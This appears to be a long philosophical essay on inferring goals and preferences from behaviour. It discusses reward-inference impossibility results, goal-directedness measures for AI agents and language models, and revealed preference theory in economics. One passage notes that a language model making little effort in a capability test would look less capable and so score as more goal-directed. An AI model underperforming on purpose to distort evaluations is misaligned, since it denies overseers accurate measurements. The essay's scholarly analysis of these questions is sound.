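Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the anti-rational pair is not needlessly complicated, although its apparent complexity is an obvious reason why few people would take it seriously. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

No fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction. Going the other way is just as cheap. To turn a program for the policy into the indifferent pair, add an instruction to ignore the reward and set the reward to zero. Writing K for complexity and c for a small constant, this gives

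K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(any fitting pair) + c.

The indifferent pair is therefore about as simple as a pair that fits the policy can be. The same argument applies to Rπ paired with a planner that maximises the next reward. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity also can't distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite.

A sensible account of a person's goals is probably longer than these, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people pay, but a sensible account must also specify how much of each price is due to bias.

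They offer this last step as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. The proofs about the other pairs hold for any "reasonable" programming language, a restriction needed because one could design a language in which the sensible account is written as a single character.

The result is also weaker than it looks as evidence that an agent might want nothing. If an agent finds the coin in any maze, the shortest program for its policy probably includes a search for the coin, and the indifferent planner must include the same search because it outputs the same policy. Setting the reward to zero only moves the goal into the planner. An agent that always steps right is different, because its shortest program needs no search. So asking whether a goal helps to describe the behaviour briefly may be more useful than asking which part of the description counts as the reward.

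### Adding assumptions about the agent

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length may penalise Rπ, because comparing every action with the policy means running the policy once per action, but the indifferent planner runs it only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the indifferent pair and both versions of Rπ, but it would still allow a pair that handles some states in one of these ways and the remaining states in another.

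Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone can't supply. One might assume, for example, that a person who fails at something easy did not want to fail. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational even though the theorem applies to them too. Boltzmann rationality is another such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong for people because it treats every mistake as noise. They hope a weaker assumption will be enough and leave the search for it to later work.

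This supports the presupposition reading. A researcher who reports that the agent wants the coin has assumed that the agent is at least roughly rational, which no amount of behaviour could establish. A defender of the guarantee reading can accept this and reply that the assumption is part of what the researcher asserts.

An observer who can see how the agent works has more evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

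Suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above a half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below a half. An observer who reads the code can tell which version is playing, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. Nobody has labelled the variables in a brain, so the observer would first have to work out what they represent.

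### Comparing agents with devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between these two stances into a calculation.

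Their informal examples show what the calculation should capture. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than saying it wants to reach the ground, because they explain why it falls along a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

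In the calculation, a device is a rule that maps what the system has seen and done directly to its next action. An agent has a goal and mostly takes the best action towards it. Let P(y | d) be the probability that device d would produce the recorded actions y, and P(y | u) the probability that an agent with goal u would. The observer gives each device a weight w_d and each goal a weight w_u, and averages:

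M_d = Σ w_d P(y | d) and M_g = Σ w_u P(y | u).

If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A class of devices that could produce almost any behaviour has to spread its probability over many possible records, so each record gets little.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object in a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon, and it made mistakes at an unknown rate ε. A device chose its action from the kind of cell in front of it and its own last action. The table gives the negative logarithm of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better explanation:

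| Path | Devices | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if agents may change goals |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.9 means odds of nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. The object that changes direction looks like a device if the observer considers only agents that keep one goal, but like an agent if the observer allows for agents that switch goals. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the object is a device. But giving each of the four actions a probability of a quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either the device or the agent description, so a high probability for one of them means only that the other did worse.

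The choice of devices also matters. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in cell 3 ten times and steps right all twenty times. Suppose also that each device has a single fixed probability of stepping right, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average, the devices produce this record with probability 1/21. If the possible goals are the two ends of the corridor, and ε is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then an agent whose goal is the right end produces the record with probability 1/21. So does an agent whose goal is the left end, because ε may be close to 1, in which case the agent nearly always steps the wrong way. The probability that the record came from an agent is therefore exactly a half, and a longer record of steps to the right wouldn't change it.

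If the devices instead have a separate habit for each cell, the same behaviour (ten steps right in cell 3 and ten in cell 4) has probability 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121 under the device hypothesis, and the probability that it came from an agent rises to 0.85.

Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective. They also consider including every computable device, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of those programs simulate agents, so describing an agent as a device would add at most a fixed length to the description, that of the simulator. They suggest counting computing time too, which would give the simulation less weight.

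### Scoring how well a utility predicts

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than a uniform guess does. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

To calculate it for a utility U, take every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. These policies have the soft, Boltzmann-like form of the maximum entropy model, with β running from very negative to very positive. Then choose the β whose policy π_β best predicts the agent's policy π. The score is

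MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what the agent actually does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In their example, a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the most that a single choice between two actions allows. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to match.

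The Boltzmann agent in cell 3 of the corridor steps right with probability 0.847. Treat this as a single decision in which stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729. With β = 10 the prediction is exactly right, and its average log-probability is

0.847 × log 0.847 + 0.153 × log 0.153 = −0.428.

A uniform guess gets log 0.5 = −0.693, so the gain is 0.265 nats. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" give the two steps the same values, so both score 0.265. "Reach the left end" also scores 0.265, with β = −10. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that minimises a utility scores as high as one that maximises it, and mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

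A fixed table that lists "right, 0.847; left, 0.153" also gains 0.265 nats, although it contains no goal. A utility is harder to fit to more decisions, because one value of β has to account for all of them, whereas a table can have a separate entry for each cell. But the score has no penalty for extra entries, and no prediction can do better on average than a table of the agent's actual probabilities. A positive score therefore shows that the agent's actions are not random with respect to the utility. Finding out whether a goal explains them better than a habit requires comparing the two, as Orseau and colleagues do.

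If the observer doesn't know the utility, MEG takes the highest score in a class of utilities, so the observer must again decide which variables those utilities may depend on. With an expressive enough class, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, the same goal that Rπ describes. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions affect one variable only through a second, the agent scores at least as high for the second as for the first. In the original corridor, the agent's steps affect whether it gets the coin only through where it ends up. Even an agent that cares only about the coin must therefore score at least as high for reaching the right end as for getting the coin.

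One of their experiments shows that the best-fitting utility can also be too narrow. They calculated optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell because more policies now did well by it, so doing well was weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, which looked like strong pursuit of those squares alone.

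### If a goal is part of the description

Dennett holds that an observer is justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work out some consequences of this view mathematically. They represent a system's goal and beliefs together as an imaginary environment, which responds to the system's actions with observations and sometimes with a success signal that the system can't see. An observer may attribute this environment to the system if the system's policy maximises the chance of at least one success there. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system "believes".

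Every system can be described as acting optimally for some goal in some environment, though the description may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible in the environment, all policies do equally well, so every policy is optimal. A description can make a system's policy the only optimal one exactly when the policy is deterministic. If a system sometimes goes left and sometimes right in the same situation, its policy is optimal only if both choices are equally good, and then any other mixture of the two is also optimal.

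We can usually attribute many combinations of goals and beliefs to the same system, which McGregor and colleagues regard as a strength. They consider it a choice whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it. Ordinary IRL treats the environment as known and infers only the goal. The ambiguity is worse when we must infer the agent's beliefs too. For example, Anna may cycle because she wants to be early and thinks cycling is faster, or because she wants to be late and thinks it is slower.

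If a goal is only something that makes a description predictive, the distinction between behavioural and internal objectives seems not to matter. On Dennett's view, it makes no difference whether the tree that seems to maximise its sunlight did the optimising or evolution did. Similarly, if AlphaGo's policy network doesn't search, it has no internal objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, but "it wants to win" still predicts its moves. That description can keep predicting them in new positions as long as what the network learned still works there.

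The argument is convincing as long as the description keeps predicting well. But an agent that always steps right and an agent that searches for the coin fit the same description until somebody moves the coin, and only a difference in how they work explains why they then behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues, who start from Dennett, concede that their score applies only to the conditions in which the behaviour was measured. They suggest that changing the conditions or reverse-engineering the system could distinguish true goals from spurious ones. So even someone who follows Dennett in refusing to ask which objective is the real one has a practical reason to examine how the system works.

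### Whether anyone can measure this objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures show how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In one, the grid contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as a mouse that is trying to find some. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score is zero for any utility the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this case, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards the cheese.

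That is true, but it matters little if one reads the score as MacDermott and colleagues do, as the amount of evidence for a goal. An empty grid provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, but an observer can get some by adding cheese. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, so the score is zero however one models the mouse's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard say instead that the verdict depends on how one models them.

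The problem of granularity is harder. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later? Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how an observer can distinguish pursuit of a goal with n conditions from pursuit of the same goal with one more condition. Swapping the cheese for cream cheese would answer one such question, but no finite set of trials can answer them all.

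This is again the problem of identifying which reward the policy pursues, though, and evidence can still partly answer whether it pursues one at all. If the mouse goes round new obstacles to get to the cheese and ignores the cheese after a large meal, a fixed sequence of turns explains its behaviour poorly, even if nobody can say exactly what the mouse wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, the one leaving may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and calculating the best behaviour quickly becomes infeasible. This limits where the measures can be used, but being hard to calculate doesn't make something depend on the beholder.

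Rajcic and Søgaard are no more optimistic about identifying goals by looking inside a network. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, so its goal of finding cheese would depend partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and found that a second classifier, given only the raw weights, could not tell which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups hardly counts as pursuing one, and they acknowledge that the second classifier may have been unsuited to the job.

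Part of their criticism is that behavioural measures confuse lacking a goal with lacking the ability to reach it. They acknowledge that a measure by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, could help with this. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by making full use of its capabilities:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return for its capabilities − random return).

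In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model can estimate the height of a single block, then simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured as accurately in the main task. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has, but most of the models they tested scored below 1.

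Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone in place of the mouse. A stone can do no better than random, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. This seems right. But the researcher has to supply the goal, so a low score may mean that the agent is pursuing something else. The capabilities are also inferred from behaviour, so a model that makes little effort in the single-block test looks less capable than it is, and this raises its score.

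For these reasons, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine tests of an agent's behaviour with an analysis of its internal representations. They note that behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer could design the environments and the agent were an optimal utility maximiser that generalised perfectly to new ones. They doubt that these strong assumptions hold for agents built from language models. Assuming optimality also presupposes that the agent has a goal, and assuming perfect generalisation presupposes that it will keep pursuing that goal in new environments.

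Rajcic and Søgaard's argument establishes at most that a verdict depends on the set of candidate goals and the set of rival explanations. Two observers who agree on both will calculate the same probability from the same record, as they would for the agent in the corridor. Rajcic and Søgaard say they don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them.

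## What a revealed preference is: a pattern of choice, a mental state or a disposition

Economists had an exact test for whether choices fit any goal long before computer scientists tried to measure goal-directedness. The test applies to shoppers who choose among bundles of goods at known prices. Its behaviour model is perfect optimality, which means the shopper picks the best bundle she can afford. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what a shopper reveals by passing the test.

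### Samuelson and the weak axiom

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson set out to derive the theory of consumer demand from choices alone. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* presents his idea as a response to critics who attacked utility as purely subjective and impossible to observe. Many later readers took him to mean that preferences are nothing but behaviour. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Francesco Guala notes that historians now dispute this reading, and that Samuelson didn't use the phrase "revealed preference" in his work until 1948.

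Suppose Anna buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y. In symbols, p·x ≥ p·y, where p is the list of prices and p·x is the cost of x. Her purchase reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that a shopper who reveals a preference for x over y never reveals one for y over x.

Write (4, 2) for four apples and two pears, and let prices of (1, 2) mean that an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2. Here are two possible records of Anna's shopping:

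| Record | Prices | She buys | It costs | The other bundle costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Inconsistent | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Consistent | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |
| Consistent | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | 8 | 10 |

In the inconsistent record, Anna buys each bundle once, and each time she turns down the other even though it is cheaper. Indifference can't explain this if she likes having more fruit, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the money left over on more. In the consistent record, she buys each bundle when the other would have cost more than the 8 she spends, so she never turns down either one for the other.

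The trivial reward for doing whatever one does fits any behaviour, but choices can violate the weak axiom because Samuelson's theory ranks bundles only by their contents. If the ranking could also depend on prices, Anna's inconsistent purchases would make sense too, since she might prefer whichever fruit is more expensive. She might also have changed her mind between the two shopping trips. A violation therefore shows that no single ranking of bundles by their contents explains both purchases, but it doesn't show that she has no goal.

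Passing the test can also be very weak evidence of preferences. Suppose a shopper with no preferences spends 8 at each pair of prices and picks a random point on each budget line. Each purchase has a one in three chance of being affordable at the other prices, and the shopper violates the axiom only if both are, so the shopper passes eight times out of nine. The test would be harder to pass by luck with a longer record in which the budget lines cross more often.

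### A utility function from a finite record

The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A without violating it. In 1950, the economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles, and showed that it has the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson had wanted to avoid.

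Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The condition it has to meet is now called the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a chain of purchases reveals that x is at least as good as y, the shopper must never buy y when x costs strictly less. Whenever a record satisfies GARP, one can find a number uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase i such that, for every pair of purchases,

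uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the utility of the bundle xᵢ, and λᵢ is what an extra unit of money is worth to the shopper at that purchase. The utility of any bundle x, including one she has never bought, is then

U(x) = the smallest value, over all purchases i, of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ).

This works because a bundle that costs no more than xᵢ at prices pᵢ can't have utility above uᵢ, and the inequalities ensure that xᵢ has utility of exactly uᵢ. Each recorded purchase is therefore among the best bundles the shopper could afford.

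For Anna's consistent record, set both λs to 1. The inequalities then require only that the utilities of (4, 2) and (2, 4) differ by no more than 2. Now let both fruits cost 1 and give her 6 to spend, so that she can afford either bundle. Three utility functions that fit the record equally well give three different predictions:

| Utility of (4, 2) | Utility of (2, 4) | Best bundle at the new prices |
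| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | (4, 2) |
| 0 | 0 | (3, 3) |
| 0 | 2 | (2, 4) |

The record still excludes some purchases. If Anna bought (5, 1) at the new prices, she would reveal that she prefers it to (4, 2), which also costs 6. But she revealed the opposite preference at prices of (1, 2), when she bought (4, 2) for 8 although (5, 1) would have cost 7. The same reasoning excludes every bundle on the new budget line with more than four apples or fewer than two. Bundles on the line with two to four apples are consistent with the record.

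Economists still use bounds of this kind. Banzhaf (2026) uses survey answers to estimate bounds on how much people value ecological improvements. If the answers violate GARP, Banzhaf looks for the preferences that minimise the violations, as measured by critical cost efficiency. This is the largest fraction of each budget that one can count as available to the shopper without producing a contradiction. Anna's inconsistent record scores 0.8, because each time she spent 10 when she could have bought the other bundle for 8. One can read this score as meaning that she is a consistent shopper who wastes up to a fifth of her money.

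### Predicting choices that nobody has observed

*Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes how economists usually predict unobserved choices from observed ones. Economists have data for only some of the sets of options that a person might face. They define a family of utility functions over all the options, with a few adjustable parameters, and estimate the parameters from the data. They then predict that the person will choose the option with the highest utility in any other set.

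A common family for two goods is

U(a, b) = α log a + (1 − α) log b,

where a is the number of apples, b is the number of pears and α is a number between 0 and 1. A shopper with this utility function spends a share α of her money on apples, whatever the prices. In the consistent record, Anna spends 4 on each fruit both times, so α is 1/2 and the fit is perfect. At the new prices, she should therefore spend 3 on each and buy (3, 3).

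The record alone allowed anything from two apples to four, so the exact prediction came from the economist's choice of family. An economist might defend that choice by showing that the family predicts other shoppers well. Anna's two purchases don't support the family over the functions in the previous table, because those also fit her purchases perfectly.

The prediction also assumes that Anna will rank bundles in the new situation as she did in the old ones, that she will again pick the best, and that nothing affects her choice except which options she has. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, point out that behavioural economists have found many exceptions to this last assumption, in which people choose differently from the same options under different "ancillary conditions". The order in which a menu lists the dishes would be one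 such condition.

An economist who wanted to know only how Anna ranks (4, 2) and (2, 4) could let her choose between them. Bernheim notes that when the weak axiom holds, a person has a strict revealed preference for x over y exactly when they choose x and not y from those two options alone. Offering Anna this choice would settle the comparison without a family of utility functions, but the economist would have to observe the choice they wanted to predict.

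### Four views of what the utility function describes

Economists can make these calculations without deciding what a preference is, but they need a view on that to explain why their predictions should succeed and what they got wrong when one fails.

Preferences could be states of mind even if choices were the only evidence economists had about them. Some economists argue instead that a preference can't be more than choice, because there is no other evidence. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute two claims to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer: that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that a theory's content consists solely in what it implies about choices. Dietrich and List reject both and point out that the second wouldn't follow even if the first were true. Archaeologists, for example, use old pots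 and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) defends the view that a preference is a pattern of choice. On this view, an economist who says that Anna prefers *a* to *b* means only that she does or would choose *a* over *b* from some specified set of options. The philosopher Christopher Clarke has also defended a view of this kind, in which "preference" is a technical term that need not have its ordinary meaning.

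If a revealed preference is a pattern of choice, its implications for unobserved conditions depend on whether the pattern includes hypothetical choices. If it includes only Anna's actual choices, it implies nothing about what she will buy at new prices. If it also includes choices she would make, it covers new prices, but the record of her actual choices contains only part of the pattern.

According to Thoma, treating preferences as patterns of choice lets economists ignore how people make decisions. They can keep their subject separate from psychology, avoid relying on doubtful theories of mental processes, and apply the same theory to agents that decide in different ways. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, adds that the preferences in decision theory are too specific to be ordinary desires. For example, a woman might drink coffee because she likes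 the taste, but have tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To describe her as consistent, an economist needs options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". On such a day she wants coffee, and may not think about meetings at all.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It ranks alternatives as the person understands them and reflects everything that influences the choice except beliefs and constraints. If Anna enjoys pears more but buys apples out of loyalty to a local grower, she prefers apples in this sense. The ranking need not be wise or carefully considered.

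People can have this kind of preference about things that nobody gets to choose. A voter can prefer one winner of an election to another, although no single voter chooses the winner. Her last vote helps to predict how she will vote between two new candidates only if it is evidence of what she thinks of their policies and personalities. Hausman's account therefore lets an economist predict choices unlike any in the record if the economist knows how the person evaluates the outcomes and what she believes about them.

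The prediction also depends on the evaluation staying the same. Hausman treats stability over time and independence of context as separate axioms, alongside the requirement that preferences determine choices. He regards them as idealisations that can be reasonable, for example when someone is choosing among a few cars over a few weeks.

Dietrich and List also hold that preferences are mental states, as real as the electrons that physicists can't observe directly. In a passage that Guala quotes, they identify mental states at least partly by their role. Beliefs represent the world to the agent, and preferences motivate the agent's actions. On this view, called functionalism, many different mechanisms could play the same role, so an economist can ascribe a preference without knowing which neurons are involved.

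For functionalists, the coffee drinker's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on most days and tea before meetings, including parts she is unaware of. Suppose an economist observes her only on days without meetings and gives coffee a higher utility than tea in all circumstances. That function summarizes the observed choices perfectly, but it misdescribes the mechanism, even if no meeting ever comes up.

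Guala thinks that preferences are belief-dependent dispositions, which are distinct from behaviour and need not be mental. An agent with such a disposition has causal properties that make it do B in circumstances C, which include the agent's beliefs. These properties are the disposition's causal basis, and they can vary. In one of Guala's examples, Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has since refused pepperoni pizza three times. The first time he had a gut feeling of revulsion, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and the third time he refused out of habit. Guala counts all three refusals as manifestations of the same preference.

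Guala argues that this definition suits economics because economists ascribe preferences to much more than individual people. When laboratory mice have to work for different kinds of water, their behaviour fits a demand curve, and hermit crabs given electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. A household or a committee can have preferences that none of its members has. Hausman accepts this point and limits his account to the preferences of people.

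The causal basis can still affect what happens in new conditions. A car buyer who compares two cars at a time, and always picks the one that is better on two out of comfort, speed and price, may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A hiring committee that votes on two candidates at a time can have the same kind of cycle. Guala points out that presenting the options differently won't remove the committee's cycle; somebody would have to change the voting rules.

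Tony's three refusals would also have different outcomes if a doctor convinced him that the pizza hadn't caused his illness. If he had decided against pepperoni because of the illness, he would no longer have a reason to refuse it. If he refused it out of revulsion, he might still feel revolted, and if he refused it out of habit, the habit might continue until something interrupted it. An economist who knows only that Tony has the disposition can't tell which of these to expect. Guala agrees that knowing more about a disposition's causal basis usually leads to better predictions.

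Guala doesn't count every regular behaviour as a preference, though. In another example, Vincent uses cocaine whatever it costs, and Guala says this puts his habit outside the scope of choice theory. The same reasoning gives a rough test for the agent that always steps right. If no change in incentives alters its behaviour, there is no preference for an economist to estimate.

### Two diners in the same restaurant

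Philosophers have often objected that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a preference can't be identical with a choice. In Guala's version, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. If Tony learns tomorrow that Vesuvio is open, he will go there, while Vincent will still go to Bella Napoli.

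An observer could work out Tony's preference by first finding out what he believes, but to infer his beliefs from his behaviour, the observer would already have to know what he prefers. Samuelson's theory avoided this circularity only because it assumed that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods. Guala thinks it is sensible to include beliefs among the circumstances of a choice, but an economist who does so gives up the original aim of doing without psychological concepts.

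Thoma accepts part of this and proposes a "limited mentalism". The economist should describe the options as the agent believes them to be, but can still treat the preference as a pattern of choice among them. Tony didn't think Vesuvio was an option, so he didn't choose Bella Napoli over it, and his dinner is no evidence of how he ranks the two.

Thoma requires the description of an option to be consistent with what the agent believes and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change what the agent chooses. For example, Tony might believe that Vesuvio has blue chairs, but the description can leave this out if the chairs' colour would not affect his choice.

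Critics object that the second condition relies on information about Tony's motives. If a feature would change his choice, the obvious reason is that he cares about it. An economist who picks out the features that would change his choice is therefore picking out the ones he cares about, even if the economist doesn't call this information about motives.

In Thoma's defence, an economist could find those features by experiment. If telling Tony that the chairs are red never changes where he eats, the economist can leave out their colour without any theory of his motives. This works for features the economist has varied, but predicting Tony's choice in a new situation requires knowing in advance which of its features would change his choice. His past choices don't reveal that unless something connects them to the new one. Thoma's proposal is therefore more useful for describing known choices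 than for predicting new ones.

Hausman also objects that, on Thoma's description, Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Vincent chooses to eat at Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, and Tony chooses to eat there when he couldn't. An observer can't see this difference, so choices are no longer as observable as revealed preference theorists wanted.

Hausman also objects to the definition of preference as what an agent "does or would" choose. Suppose someone has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast. If preferring toast requires actually choosing it, he has no such preference. If it requires only that he never chooses bran flakes when toast is available, he automatically prefers toast, and by the same reasoning he also prefers bran flakes. Both results are absurd, so the definition has to rely on what he would choose. But that requires him to be disposed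 now to choose toast if he believed he had the choice. Hausman concludes that a disposition that depends on belief in this way is a mentalist preference.

The last step is the weakest, because Guala describes preferences in almost the same words and denies that they have to be mental. The rest of Hausman's argument is convincing without it. Once the definition includes choices that nobody has made, an economist who ascribes a preference claims more than the record of actual choices contains, whether or not the extra part is mental.

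### Whether a preference can cause a choice

A second common objection is that a preference can't explain a choice if the two are the same thing. If Tony's preference for Vesuvio is just his choosing Vesuvio, it can't cause that choice, because nothing causes itself. Yet economists seem to treat preferences as causes, for example when they study how a change in people's preferences would affect a social norm.

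Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that the charge of circularity and the demand for causes both assume a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She recommends a unificationist view, on which a theory explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns. A single utility function that fits all Anna's purchases would explain them in this sense, whatever caused them.

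*Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2023) goes further and argues that preferences can sometimes be causal explanations even when they are understood as behaviour. This can happen when many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, when the agent's own preferences can't be separated from the surroundings that help produce it, or when those surroundings are themselves an important cause. For example, if a shop puts sweets at the till, its layout may explain what people buy better than any fact about a particular customer.

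Unification gives an economist little reason to expect a pattern to continue. Anna's past purchases don't make her buy anything next week. If somebody had once pushed her hand towards the pears, her later purchases would probably have been the same. Her earlier and later purchases are alike because something else causes both, and an economist who relies on the pattern is relying on that cause to persist. It could be an evaluation, a habit or the layout of the shop. If it is the layout, the pattern may end when she goes to a different shop.

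### What each view implies about new choices

Suppose an economist ascribes to Anna the utility function that splits her spending equally. She then goes shopping with 6 to spend when both fruits cost 1, knows what is on sale, and buys (4, 2) instead of (3, 3). The function still fits both of her earlier purchases. Whether the economist said something false depends on what a preference is:

| What a preference is | What the economist claimed | Reading it supports |
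| --- | --- | --- |
| A pattern in actual choices | Her recorded purchases fit the function | Presupposition |
| A pattern that includes choices she would make | She would buy (3, 3) at the new prices | Guarantee |
| A total comparative evaluation | She ranks (3, 3) above the other bundles she could afford | Guarantee, while the evaluation lasts |
| A functional mental state | She is in a state that would motivate her to buy (3, 3) | Guarantee, while the state lasts |
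| A belief-dependent disposition | She is disposed to buy (3, 3) if she has the right beliefs | Guarantee, while the disposition lasts |

The economist's statement remains true only if a preference consists of actual choices. If a preference is instead a mental state or a disposition, the statement was false if it was about Anna at the time of the new purchase. If it was about her at the time of the record, it could still have been true, because evaluations and dispositions can change. Even a disposition that she still has may not show in what she does.

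The guarantee also covers only the options as the economist describes them. "She prefers coffee to tea" applies to every morning, but it is false of Thoma's coffee drinker. Adding "on days without a meeting" makes the statement more likely to be true, but then it can't be used to predict what she will choose on the day of a meeting.

These differences affect what an economist claims by ascribing a preference, but not what the choices show. Even an economist who holds a view that supports the guarantee reading can infer Anna's preference from her purchases only by assuming that she knew the options, chose the best one and ranked bundles the same way both times. These assumptions can all be false even when the function fits, as it does for most shoppers who buy at random. The guarantee reading can therefore be right about what an ascribed preference means while the presupposition reading is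 right about how the economist inferred it.

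## What having a disposition does and does not guarantee

On most of these views of preference, an economist who says that Anna prefers one bundle also says that she is disposed to choose it. Suppose an agent with a given reward is likewise disposed to pursue it, and the researcher has inferred that reward correctly. Whether the agent will pursue it in new conditions then depends on how dispositions relate to behaviour. Philosophers have mostly studied that relation in things without minds, such as glasses, wires and poisons.

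The obvious answer is the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to do B in C if and only if x would do B if C occurred.

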